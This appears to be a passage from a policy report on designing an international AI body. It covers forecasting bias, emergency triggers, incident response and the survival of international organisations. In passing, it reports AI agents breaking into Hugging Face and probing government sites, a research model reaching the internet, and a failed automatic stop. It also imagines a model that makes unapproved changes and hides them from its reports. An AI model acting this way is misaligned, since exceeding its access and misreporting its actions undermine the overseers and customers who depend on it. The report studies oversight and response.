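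Critics on the other side say that Washington has captured the agency. *International Energy Agency reanimates fossil fuels growth scenario* (2025), by the investor group Follow This, says the agency gave in to US pressure. In *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*, Beer (2025) quotes the climate analyst Bill Hare calling Current Policies a "zombie scenario". Corporate Knights describes a back-channel campaign that threatened to withhold the American contribution. Republicans on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2025) welcomed the change as a "course correction" they had been requesting, but did not claim to have forced it.

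Pressure probably influenced the 2025 decision, although the public record can't prove it. The 2026 edition is better evidence of how far the influence went. Three months before the American deadline, the agency still published the scenario Wright most wanted it to drop, and added a case in which oil and gas decline more steeply. American pressure seems to have changed the range of scenarios and the ministers' priorities more than the analysis within each scenario.

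An AI body would face similar disputes over its baseline. Its forecasters could assume that developers will keep only their existing safety measures, or that they will also deliver the ones they have promised. A government that hosts leading developers would probably prefer the second assumption.

### Political bias in economic forecasts

Economists have tested another forecasting institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for political bias. The IMF forecasts growth and inflation for nearly every country and also lends to many of them. A basic test compares its forecasts with what happened:

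Forecast − outcome = a + b × political closeness + other factors

If politics plays no part, b should be close to zero. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts* (2008), Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland ran tests of this kind on 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. They found that countries that voted with the United States at the UN received lower inflation forecasts as their elections approached. Countries that owed the IMF a lot of money also received lower inflation forecasts. They call this "defensive forecasting". A lender has a reason to make its largest borrowers look healthy.

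Later work suggests the problem is concentrated in important cases. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2014 that forecasts for countries with IMF loans were mostly unbiased, but tended to be too optimistic when the loan was exceptionally large and the case prominent. Staff often corrected these optimistic forecasts at the first review.

Such errors can be large. When the IMF agreed to lend to Greece in 2010, it projected that the economy would shrink by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012, but its 2013 review put the actual fall at 17%. Politics may have contributed, since a gloomier forecast would have made the loan harder to defend, but the IMF also underestimated how much spending cuts would hurt the economy.

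Sometimes leaders interfere more directly. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank, concluded that staff had altered China's data in the bank's 2018 ranking of business conditions after pressure from senior leaders. China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. The bank's former chief executive rejected the findings, but the bank stopped publishing the ranking.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a bias in AI forecasts statistically. Dreher and colleagues could draw on up to about 1,100 observations for each kind of forecast, covering 157 countries over seven years. If an AI body's forecasts typically missed by 10 percentage points and were 2 points too favourable to one member's developers, researchers would need about 200 independent forecasts for that member and 200 for the others. Only then would the gap be twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling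 out chance. A body that scored only 20 forecasts a year would take two decades to produce that many.

### Making pressure harder to apply

Statistics would take too long to expose interference, so the body's rules have to make it difficult from the start.

The easiest protection is for the body to publish its methods. It should release its definitions, code and every past forecast, so that outsiders can repeat the work and notice unexplained changes. The Senate staff were right to ask the IEA for this, whatever their motives. Confidential inputs make it harder, because companies often refuse to publish the information that most improves an AI forecast. The body could publish one forecast based on public evidence, state whether confidential evidence changed its view, and release the details once the AI model concerned was no longer commercially important.

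Publishing several scenarios reduces the temptation to fight over a single official forecast, provided that nobody can remove a scenario at short notice. The body could fix its set of scenarios for five years and require a published explanation for any change. It should always include one scenario in which policies stay as they are and one in which governments and companies keep their promises. But a larger set makes it easier for a minister to pick a convenient scenario. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible futures in the latest energy outlook, which is usually enough to find one. Adding short-range probabilities, which people can score against what happens, would limit that freedom.

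Protecting the staff from government pressure matters at least as much. Birol is serving his third four-year term as head of the IEA, and each reappointment needed the support of member governments. Limiting the forecasting body's head to a single term of about seven years would remove that source of pressure. The forecasters should be permanent employees, not officials on loan from governments, and should keep a public record of any government request to change a draft. Governments could publish objections next to a forecast but not edit it, just as the UN's AI panel doesn't need government approval for its findings.

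The body should also avoid relying on one large contributor. The United States has provided about 23% of the IEA's regular budget, or 14% once voluntary contributions are included. The regular budget was €30.6 million when the Senate staff wrote, so the American share was about €7 million, a small sum for a government but not for the agency. A member can put financial pressure on the agency without leaving. *US two years behind on payments to energy club* (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026) cites two officials who said in February that the United States was two years behind on its dues.

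If an AI body had the same shares and capped each member's at 10%, the other members would together pay about 17% more. They could afford this with a budget of this size, and a reserve equal to one year of the largest contribution would cover a member's sudden exit. The body would also need to limit voluntary contributions for named projects, which supplied about a third of the IEA's budget in 2017 and let a donor shape the work without a vote.

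If the United States left an AI body, the other members could easily cover its dues, but they might lose access to information from most of the leading developers. If the body had signed agreements directly with those companies, they could keep reporting to it after the country left, unless Washington ordered them to stop.

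## What would count as an AI emergency, and what states could do together

An emergency procedure helps only if somebody starts it in time. The International Energy Agency's treaty ties oil sharing to a 7% loss of supply. The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on expert judgement. The nuclear notification convention of 1986 obliges the state where an accident happens to tell the others.

| | Measured quantity | Expert judgement | Duty to notify |
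|---|---|---|---|
| Example | IEA oil sharing | WHO emergency declaration | Nuclear accident convention |
| Who starts it | The secretariat, from supply data | The director-general, after hearing outside experts | The government of the state where the accident happened |
| What it can compel | Lower consumption and the sharing of oil | Nothing, since the recommendations are advisory | A message containing specified facts |
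| How it can fail | Serious damage occurs below the threshold, as in 1979 | Experts disagree and the declaration comes late | The government stays silent |

Oil importers probably accepted binding duties because they could agree beforehand what a 7% loss of supply meant. Governments have been much less willing to bind themselves to an expert panel's future conclusions.

### The WHO's declaration and COVID-19

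China was slow to report SARS, which reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. Two years later, WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations. A government now has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak and another 24 to tell WHO if it might be an international emergency. Governments must always report four diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. They must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

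WHO can also follow up press reports and ask a government to confirm them. The director-general consults a committee of outside experts and then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months. A government that goes much further, for example by closing its borders, has to explain its reasons to WHO.

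| Date | COVID-19 timeline |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office finds a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan |
| 3 January 2020 | China answers WHO's request for information |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's committee is divided, and the director-general makes no declaration |
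| 30 January | He declares an emergency, with fewer than 100 known cases outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come a week earlier. It was more critical of what happened next. The declaration didn't oblige governments to act, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month because most of them waited to see whether the disease would reach them.

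Critics accused WHO of overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was mild for most patients, and of reacting too slowly to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. It declared the Ebola emergency more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died.

Members amended the rules in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The director-general can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a disease that is spreading widely, or probably will, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The director-general's recommendations remain advisory. Negotiators considered adding an early alert for events short of an emergency but left it out. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026. Members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it could not open for signature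 until they had settled an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, set off radiation alarms. Swedish officials questioned Moscow, which announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after it happened.

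Governments had a notification convention ready for signature within five months. It covers accidents in which radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. The state responsible must immediately report what happened, when and where, either directly to the countries at risk or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must then keep supplying information that helps them limit the damage. States also name contact points that the agency can reach at any hour.

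The convention sets no radiation level that triggers the duty, so each government judges for itself whether an accident is significant. It also gives the agency no power to send inspectors or punish states that fail to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied being the source, and no state ever reported an accident.

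Even so, Europe knew about the ruthenium because radioactive particles drift across borders, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Other countries have no similar way to detect a fault in an AI model running in a company's data centre. The company also learns of the fault before its own government does, so an AI convention would need companies to notify governments as well as governments to notify one another. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then coordinate any containment.

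### What an AI trigger could measure

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of AI triggers so far. It presents a flowchart with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, including whether AI helped cause it, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether anyone can reverse it. When the team applied the flowchart to ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the cases, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some differently.

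A capability threshold is the earliest possible trigger because it is based on what a model could do, even if no one has misused it yet. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its safety framework, so it tightened monitoring. If governments used such a threshold as a trigger, it would often cause false alarms, since many dangerous abilities never lead to an attack. It would also miss a model whose abilities the tests failed to bring out. Governments would also have to agree on where to set the threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers publish quite different thresholds, that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a model has crossed one, and that disputes over where the threshold should be or whether a model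 has crossed it can block action.

Waiting for a confirmed incident before declaring an emergency avoids most false alarms but delays the response. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues note that the same law treats the theft of a model as a critical incident only once it has caused death, injury or property damage. By then, the thief may have made copies. They would escalate three kinds of event immediately, as WHO does with smallpox: the theft of a model, a developer's loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

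The number of incidents alone would be a poor trigger for an emergency response. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. Most of these would not justify urgently contacting a minister, and some of the increase may reflect more reporting.

Simultaneous failures are more informative. Suppose five power companies each have a serious software failure in one hour out of every thousand. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more companies fail in a given hour is about one in 100 million, so a shared cause is far more likely. But that cause may have nothing to do with AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals.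 A trigger based on simultaneous failures would also miss a fault that reached one country in March and another in May. EU rules for the financial sector deal with this by making firms combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

Near misses could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, and aviation authorities investigate serious ones without assigning blame. They are also the easiest to argue about, because somebody has to estimate harm that didn't happen. A body that treated every near miss as an emergency would soon lose its members' attention. The opposite risk is that companies don't report near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI rules required them to as of April 2026.

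Some false alarms are unavoidable when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a body receives 1,000 reports a year, of which five concern real emergencies. A trigger that catches four of the five and wrongly goes off for 2% of the other reports would produce about 20 false alarms alongside the four real ones. That would be tolerable if each false alarm led only to an unnecessary phone call, but not if each one shut down a widely used model. An AI body should therefore set a low threshold for sending warnings and a much higher one for asking companies or governments to stop something.

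### Who can carry out a response

A warning is the easiest joint response. Suspending a model or restricting its computing power is harder because it requires control over machines. The table compares the developer, the host state where it is based, and the user states where its customers work.

| Response | Developer | Host state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually knows first and can tell everyone | Can alert other governments | Can alert its own operators once it knows |
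| Technical help | Has the staff who know the model best | Can lend experts from its AI institute | Can request help and open affected systems to investigators |
| Patches | Can correct its own model | Can demand a fix but rarely write one | Can make operators install fixes to their software |
| Suspending a model | Can stop a model on servers it controls | Can order the developer to stop | Can ban its use at home |
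| Restricting compute | Can limit its own use | Can order data centres on its territory to cut off a customer | Can do the same on its own territory |

The companies that host a model may also be able to stop it when the developer can't or won't. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, businesses that offer AI products, and their users each to secure the systems they control. Once people have downloaded a model, the main responses left are warnings, repairs to vulnerable software, and limits on the largest computers running it.

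OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how much a developer can do alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold. In late September, it announced another pause after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

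No international body took part in these decisions, and none could have carried them out. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they must pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If every step took its full time, the process would last about an hour, with all but 1% of it spent noticing the problem and deciding whether it is real.

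The 35-second figure covers OpenAI's research work, not the models its customers use. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic stop failed in September and a training run continued for two and a half hours after monitoring had flagged it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A small secretariat could not watch these systems in the company's place.

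A company's pause doesn't bind its rivals. Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The host state can compel a company that refuses, as the United States did when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June. A user state can only protect its own territory or ask for help, so most members would use an international body mainly to reach the few people who can stop a model.

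### A fault in payments and power, hour by hour

Imagine a Californian company supplies a model to 200 payment firms and electricity companies around the world. A Kenyan payment firm uses it to approve transfers, and a German grid operator uses it to adjust equipment settings. The company then discovers that the model sometimes makes changes nobody approved and leaves them out of its reports.

| Hour | What happens | Who knows | Who must notify | Who can decide and act |
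|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring flags the behaviour | The company's duty staff | Nobody yet | Duty staff can investigate or stop the model |
| 1 | Staff can't rule out a real fault | The company's leaders | Possibly the company, within 24 hours, if lives are in imminent danger | The leaders can suspend the model at once or in stages |
| 3 | The company warns the customers it can identify | The Kenyan firm and others | No new duty | Customers can switch to a fallback if they have one |
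| 6 | The company calls US officials | The US government | No treaty obliges Washington to tell Kenya or Germany | Washington can order a suspension |
| 10 | The German operator finds altered settings | The operator, then German officials | The operator, within 24 hours, under EU cybersecurity rules | Germany can order its operators to disconnect the model |
| 24 | Two national AI institutes reproduce the fault | Their governments | No general duty to share the result | Governments can recommend a common fallback |
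| 48 | The company offers a corrected version | All known customers | The company, under the EU's voluntary code, if the fault has seriously disrupted infrastructure | Each operator decides whether to reconnect |

In this example, Germany learns of the fault late because its grid operator gets the model through a software supplier. The developer's contract is with the supplier, so the developer may not know that a power grid depends on the model. German officials find out only because an engineer notices the wrong settings.

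The hardest decision, whether to suspend the model immediately, comes in the first hour. If 150 of the 200 customers have a working fallback, an immediate suspension would protect them but might stop payments or endanger power supplies at the other 50. Leaving the model running could damage all 200. A staged suspension would be better. The 150 would switch to their fallbacks at once, while the other 50 kept the model for a few hours with a person approving every action. But the company can't plan this unless it knows which customers have a working fallback.

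An international body could help most by collecting that information from its members beforehand, along with phone numbers that are answered at night. It would have to guard the list, since an attacker could use it to choose targets. In an emergency, the body's duty officer could alert every affected member in the first few hours and tell the company which services needed more time.

A committee would be too slow to make this decision. It took eleven days to agree on the 2026 oil release, and the International Health Regulations allow a government up to 72 hours just to report an outbreak.

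Voluntary channels would help, but not reliably. OpenAI warned the American agencies whose websites its agents had used in unexpected ways, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It aims to disclose simple cases publicly within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. But Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and this fault would involve at least 200 third parties. The alerts promised in the Paris Call have no deadline.

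Governments would have more to do together after the second day. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 2024 after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, which took days. Operators in this scenario would likewise have to find every change the model had made and undo the harmful ones. Members could share a tested method for finding those changes and lend engineers to countries with few of their own.

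### Plans and exercises

States rehearse their responses to nuclear accidents. In June 2025, more than 75 countries took part in the IAEA's 36-hour full-scale exercise, which simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant. No published AI exercise appears to come close to that scale.

The best-documented government exercises are American. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident. About 150 people from American agencies, companies and foreign governments took part. The exercises led to a guide, published in January 2025, on what companies and agencies should tell one another about a cyber incident involving AI, though sharing remained voluntary.

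RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2025 on exercises in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, a terrorist group or AI acting on its own. This is a problem for any joint response, because governments with different intelligence could blame different attackers and so want different measures.

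Mengesha and colleagues instead avoid having to predict the crisis. They describe varied scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, including who would detect the problem and who would have legal power to stop it. They use eight scenarios for each of four threats: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI-assisted seizures of power. International joint action ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only measures that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%. They call these results illustrative because they rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, each at most twice. The pattern still fits OpenAI's pauses, in which the decisive step was to stop the model.

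The incidents of 2026 also exposed poor coordination between the organisations involved, according to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026). It recommends that AI developers, cloud companies and regulators jointly write a procedure that defines a reportable incident, requires a record of evidence to be preserved and sets terms for independent access to that record. It cites Israeli and Jordanian responders, who rehearsed an earthquake response and developed a joint procedure. Their example suggests that governments with difficult relations can still cooperate on a narrow practical task.

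Chatham House proposes that governments agree on "red lines" in advance, so that crossing one automatically starts a procedure, such as reporting an AI-assisted attempt to design a biological weapon. It also notes that international organisations can adopt their own crisis procedures without waiting for a treaty. Some countries have begun to prepare at home, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares them partly on their emergency plans and exercises with AI scenarios. A useful next exercise would have several governments and a developer practise a staged suspension together, with some participants unavailable and some of the information wrong.

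### Emergencies slow enough for a committee

Many AI emergencies, however, may last much longer than a weekend. Gomez and colleagues describe harms with no clear beginning, which they call standing conditions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would trigger an international alarm, and a permanent alarm would be useless.

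For these harms they propose watching for unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. If companies normally recorded 100 serious cases per million users each month, members might agree to investigate at 130, or after three months of steady increases. Developers would first have to define the harms the same way and report them continuously, which they don't yet do. A committee is well suited to negotiating those definitions, and a delay of a few weeks would rarely ruin the result.

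Other dangers come with advance notice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. A committee could use the months of warning to arrange extra testing or get vulnerable software repaired. If thieves stole a model, the committee could spend months afterwards coordinating efforts to find copies and repair likely targets.

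Chatham House expects large multilateral meetings to be too slow during the emergency itself, and the response to COVID-19 suggests that extra time doesn't guarantee action. An AI body could act immediately and let members review the decision afterwards by borrowing a rule from the IEA's treaty, which lets measures go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Its duty officer would send warnings immediately and could ask a company or its host government for a temporary suspension. The members would meet within two days, and the request would stand unless they voted to withdraw it. The company or government could still refuse, unless members had agreed by treaty to make such requests binding.

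## What keeps international bodies alive, and whether they can keep pace with AI

Governments would want an AI body to outlast several elections, but its tests and thresholds could be out of date within months. International organisations tend to last, especially large ones. But many stop doing useful work long before they close, and few have had to keep up with anything that changes as fast as AI.

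### How international organisations end

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a census of 561 international organisations created since 1815, of which 218 (39%) no longer exist. About half of those 218 closed within 20 years of their founding. In 101 cases another organisation absorbed the body or took over its work, so cooperation often continued after the original body closed.

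In the census, European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to close as global ones, and technical and scientific bodies lasted longer than most. Bodies with many members were also less likely to close, though this may be because successful organisations attract members. The census leaves out organisations that other organisations created, so it offers no direct evidence about bodies like the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up by resolution.

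Debre and Dijkstra studied which design features help international bodies survive. They chose 150 organisations from a list of 534 to represent different regions and policy fields. By 2014, 89 of these still operated, 36 had shut down, new organisations had replaced 16, and existing ones had absorbed nine.

They used a Cox model, which estimates how a feature changes a body's risk of dying compared with other bodies of the same age. With a single yes-or-no feature, it is:

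Risk of death at age t = baseline risk at age t × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 if the body has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the size of the effect. For a secretariat of more than 50 permanent staff, β was −2.22 in a full model of the years since 1945. Since e^−2.22 is about 0.11, bodies with secretariats that large had roughly a ninth of the risk of those with smaller ones. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 2% to 59% of the smaller bodies' risk.

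Only four organisations with large secretariats died outright. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and the Soviet-led economic bloc COMECON, ended after major political upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is a more worrying precedent for AI because it worked on computing policy, and Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a rapidly changing field and competition from UNESCO. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), by the same researchers, looks beyond this sample and finds 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

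The staffing result has weaknesses. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 bodies, and most of the bodies without them had failed. They counted a body as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Powerful governments also pay for large staffs at organisations they already want to keep, so growing past 50 employees wouldn't protect an AI body by itself.

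Bodies that used majority voting were more likely than others to die in roughly their first ten years, and less likely afterwards. An AI body with IEA-style voting might therefore need particularly strong support from its founders in its first decade.

### Surviving without doing the job

An organisation can keep its building, staff and annual meeting while achieving very little. Gray (2018) calls such bodies zombies in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*. She used data from 1948 to 2013 to study 70 organisations that aim to create free trade among their members.

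For each year, Gray estimated how much the members would normally trade, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language. Suppose the estimate is $10 billion. The organisation counts as alive if its members trade at least that much and it meets at least once a year. If they trade only $8 billion but the organisation still meets, it is a zombie. If it has stopped operating, it is dead, however much its members trade. About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

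An organisation can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994 after Libya refused to take over its presidency. It held a full meeting again in 2012.

Gray attributes the differences mainly to the quality of the staff and their freedom to act. She couldn't measure staff quality directly, so she used the hardship pay that the US State Department sets for each secretariat's city, which ranges from nothing in Brussels to 50% of salary in Freetown. Bodies in unattractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and bodies whose staff had real influence over policy were more likely to be alive. A review of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, found that young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs. An AI body could lose its best staff even in a pleasant city, because they could earn far more at an AI company.

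Trade is a rough measure of what these organisations achieve, because it also depends on many other things. It also misses bodies that succeed at something else. Gray gives the example of the West African bloc ECOWAS, which achieved little on trade but became effective at peacekeeping. In a later policy brief, Gray compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, which helps to distinguish a temporary slowdown from a lasting decline.

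A new AI body would have no past record, and it could meet often without being useful. Better tests of its usefulness would be whether its forecasts were more accurate than a simple trend line and whether its warnings reached members in time for them to act. A body that failed both tests for several years would be a "zombie", still operating but not useful, even if many governments attended its annual conference.

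### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's withdrawals from international bodies are a severe test of these theories. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), a presidential memorandum dated 7 January 2026, lists 35 non-UN organisations and 31 UN bodies and orders withdrawal from them "as soon as possible". For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

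The list includes the IPCC, the usual model for a scientific panel on AI, and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). It doesn't include the IEA, which the United States has separately threatened to leave. The list also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, so a technical remit offered little protection. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that US funding for the Great Lakes Fishery Commission, which controls parasitic lampreys, continued at about its previous level into the 2025 fiscal year, while many equally obscure bodies lost funding.

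President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, by which time the government had stopped its funding and withdrawn its personnel. WHO's website describes the American notice as pending consideration by its governing bodies. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if about $280 million in dues remains unpaid.

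The United States had provided about 18% of WHO's funding, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025), which also reports that WHO expected to have 2,371 fewer posts by June 2026. WHO cut its proposed base budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025), which attributes the cut to a wider financial crisis that the American exit made worse. The other members agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20% (WHO, 2025). In November, WHO was still $1.06 billion short, nearly a quarter of the new budget, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026* (2025).

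IRENA is much smaller, and it shows more clearly how a body can survive but weaken. Antara News' *US withdrawal won't affect energy transition support in ASEAN* reports that in January 2026 the director-general said IRENA had received no formal notice of withdrawal, so the United States remained a full member with financial obligations. IRENA (2026) reported record participation of more than 1,500 people at its assembly that month. But Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* cites an anonymous source saying the United States had not paid its $5 million dues for 2025 and was not expected to pay for 2026. That left the operating budget 22% short. The agency stopped hiring senior staff and used interns and junior employees instead. If Gray is right about staff quality, the staffing change will do more harm than the loss of one delegation at the assembly.

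According to IRENA's summary of the meeting, its finance committee asked the secretariat to prepare a budget without the American contribution. An AI body could prepare such a budget before it opened, while its members were still agreeing on how much each would contribute.

The United Nations has also shrunk. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than in 2025, and argues that spending less doesn't solve a $4.2 billion payment problem. American officials present the cuts as reform. In IANS's *US defends sweeping UN overhaul under 'America First'* (2026), Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, argues that the UN had grown far beyond its original purpose of keeping the peace. Cuts can help an organisation that has taken on too much, but a body that doesn't know when its members will pay can't plan even its essential work.

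WHO, IRENA and the UN all still operate, which fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding about large secretariats, although it is too early to be sure. Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organisation's death, and that the risk rises with the share of members that leave. But the exit of a dominant regional power can prompt reform or make the organisation more resilient. Argentina also gave notice that it was leaving WHO, but two departures are only about 1% of the membership.

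### How the IEA adapted, and why some members founded another agency

The IEA has lasted partly because it now analyses other energy topics as well as oil, including gas, coal, electricity, renewable energy, energy efficiency and the minerals used in batteries. In 2015 it created a looser status than membership, called association, first for China, Indonesia and Thailand. India, Brazil, South Africa and others followed. The agency says members and associates account for about 80% of world energy use, up from 40% before association began.

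Associate members of the International Energy Agency share data and join in its analysis, but they have no vote and no duty to hold oil stocks. Adding them has therefore improved the agency's knowledge of world energy much more than its ability to respond to a crisis. India asked for full membership in 2023, but the agency's treaty reserves that for OECD countries, and India is not one.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) emergency duties have not expanded as much as its analysis. Members must hold oil stocks but have no similar IEA obligation for gas. When Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, the agency published advice on saving gas, while the European Union set binding storage targets for its members. An AI body would probably develop in the same uneven way. Its staff could start testing a new kind of AI system within weeks, but members might take years to accept emergency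 duties that covered it.

Some IEA members had already decided that the agency was adapting too slowly. Germany, Denmark and Spain led the campaign for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), whose supporters thought the IEA favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The IEA's low solar projections supported their complaint. In January 2009, 75 countries signed IRENA's founding treaty in Bonn. The new agency was open to all UN members and gave each an equal vote.

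Germany, Denmark and Spain stayed in the IEA, so a study of whether organisations survive would not record a failure. But the agency had lost its chance to be the only intergovernmental centre for energy analysis, and governments now had to fund two organisations. If an AI body's leading members kept it focused on the risks they cared about most, other countries could also turn to a second organisation, such as China's new one in Shanghai.

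### How quickly a report goes out of date

The growth of a capability measure between two reports follows a simple formula:

Growth = 2^(months between reports / doubling time in months)

In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the measure doubles 3.33 times a year, so it grows about tenfold between annual reports. The table also shows METR's older estimate of seven months.

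| Interval | Example | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A quarterly forecast | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 11 months | Negotiating the IEA treaty, or the UN AI panel's founding resolution | 8 times | 3 times |
| 12 months | The UN panel's annual report | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | IRENA's treaty, from signature to entry into force | 32 times | 6 times |
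| 6 years | An IPCC assessment cycle | About 1 million times | About 1,200 times |

Nobody should read the last row as a forecast, because no one knows whether either trend will last six years.

The delay is longer than the gap between reports, because authors stop collecting evidence before they publish. If they stop two months before publication and the next edition comes out a year after publication, readers' evidence will be 14 months old by the time it is replaced. At the faster rate, the measure will have grown about fifteenfold over those 14 months.

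The International AI Safety Report has already had to deal with the problem of keeping pace with AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between the two editions, the team published two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November.

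The October update cut the longest wait for new material on capabilities from about twelve months to under nine. At a 3.6-month doubling time, growth is roughly tenfold over the longer wait and fivefold over the shorter one. The updates came only about six weeks apart, and each subject got just one during the year, so regular intervals would have made them more useful.

Some parts of such a report date quickly, but others, such as an explanation of how thieves might steal a model or of what a safety law requires, can stay accurate for years. An AI body could therefore publish test results as they arrive, revise forecasts every quarter and issue its long assessment once a year. Continuous publication needs no treaty, but it leaves less time for review, so the staff would have to mark provisional results clearly.

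### Changing the rules without a new treaty

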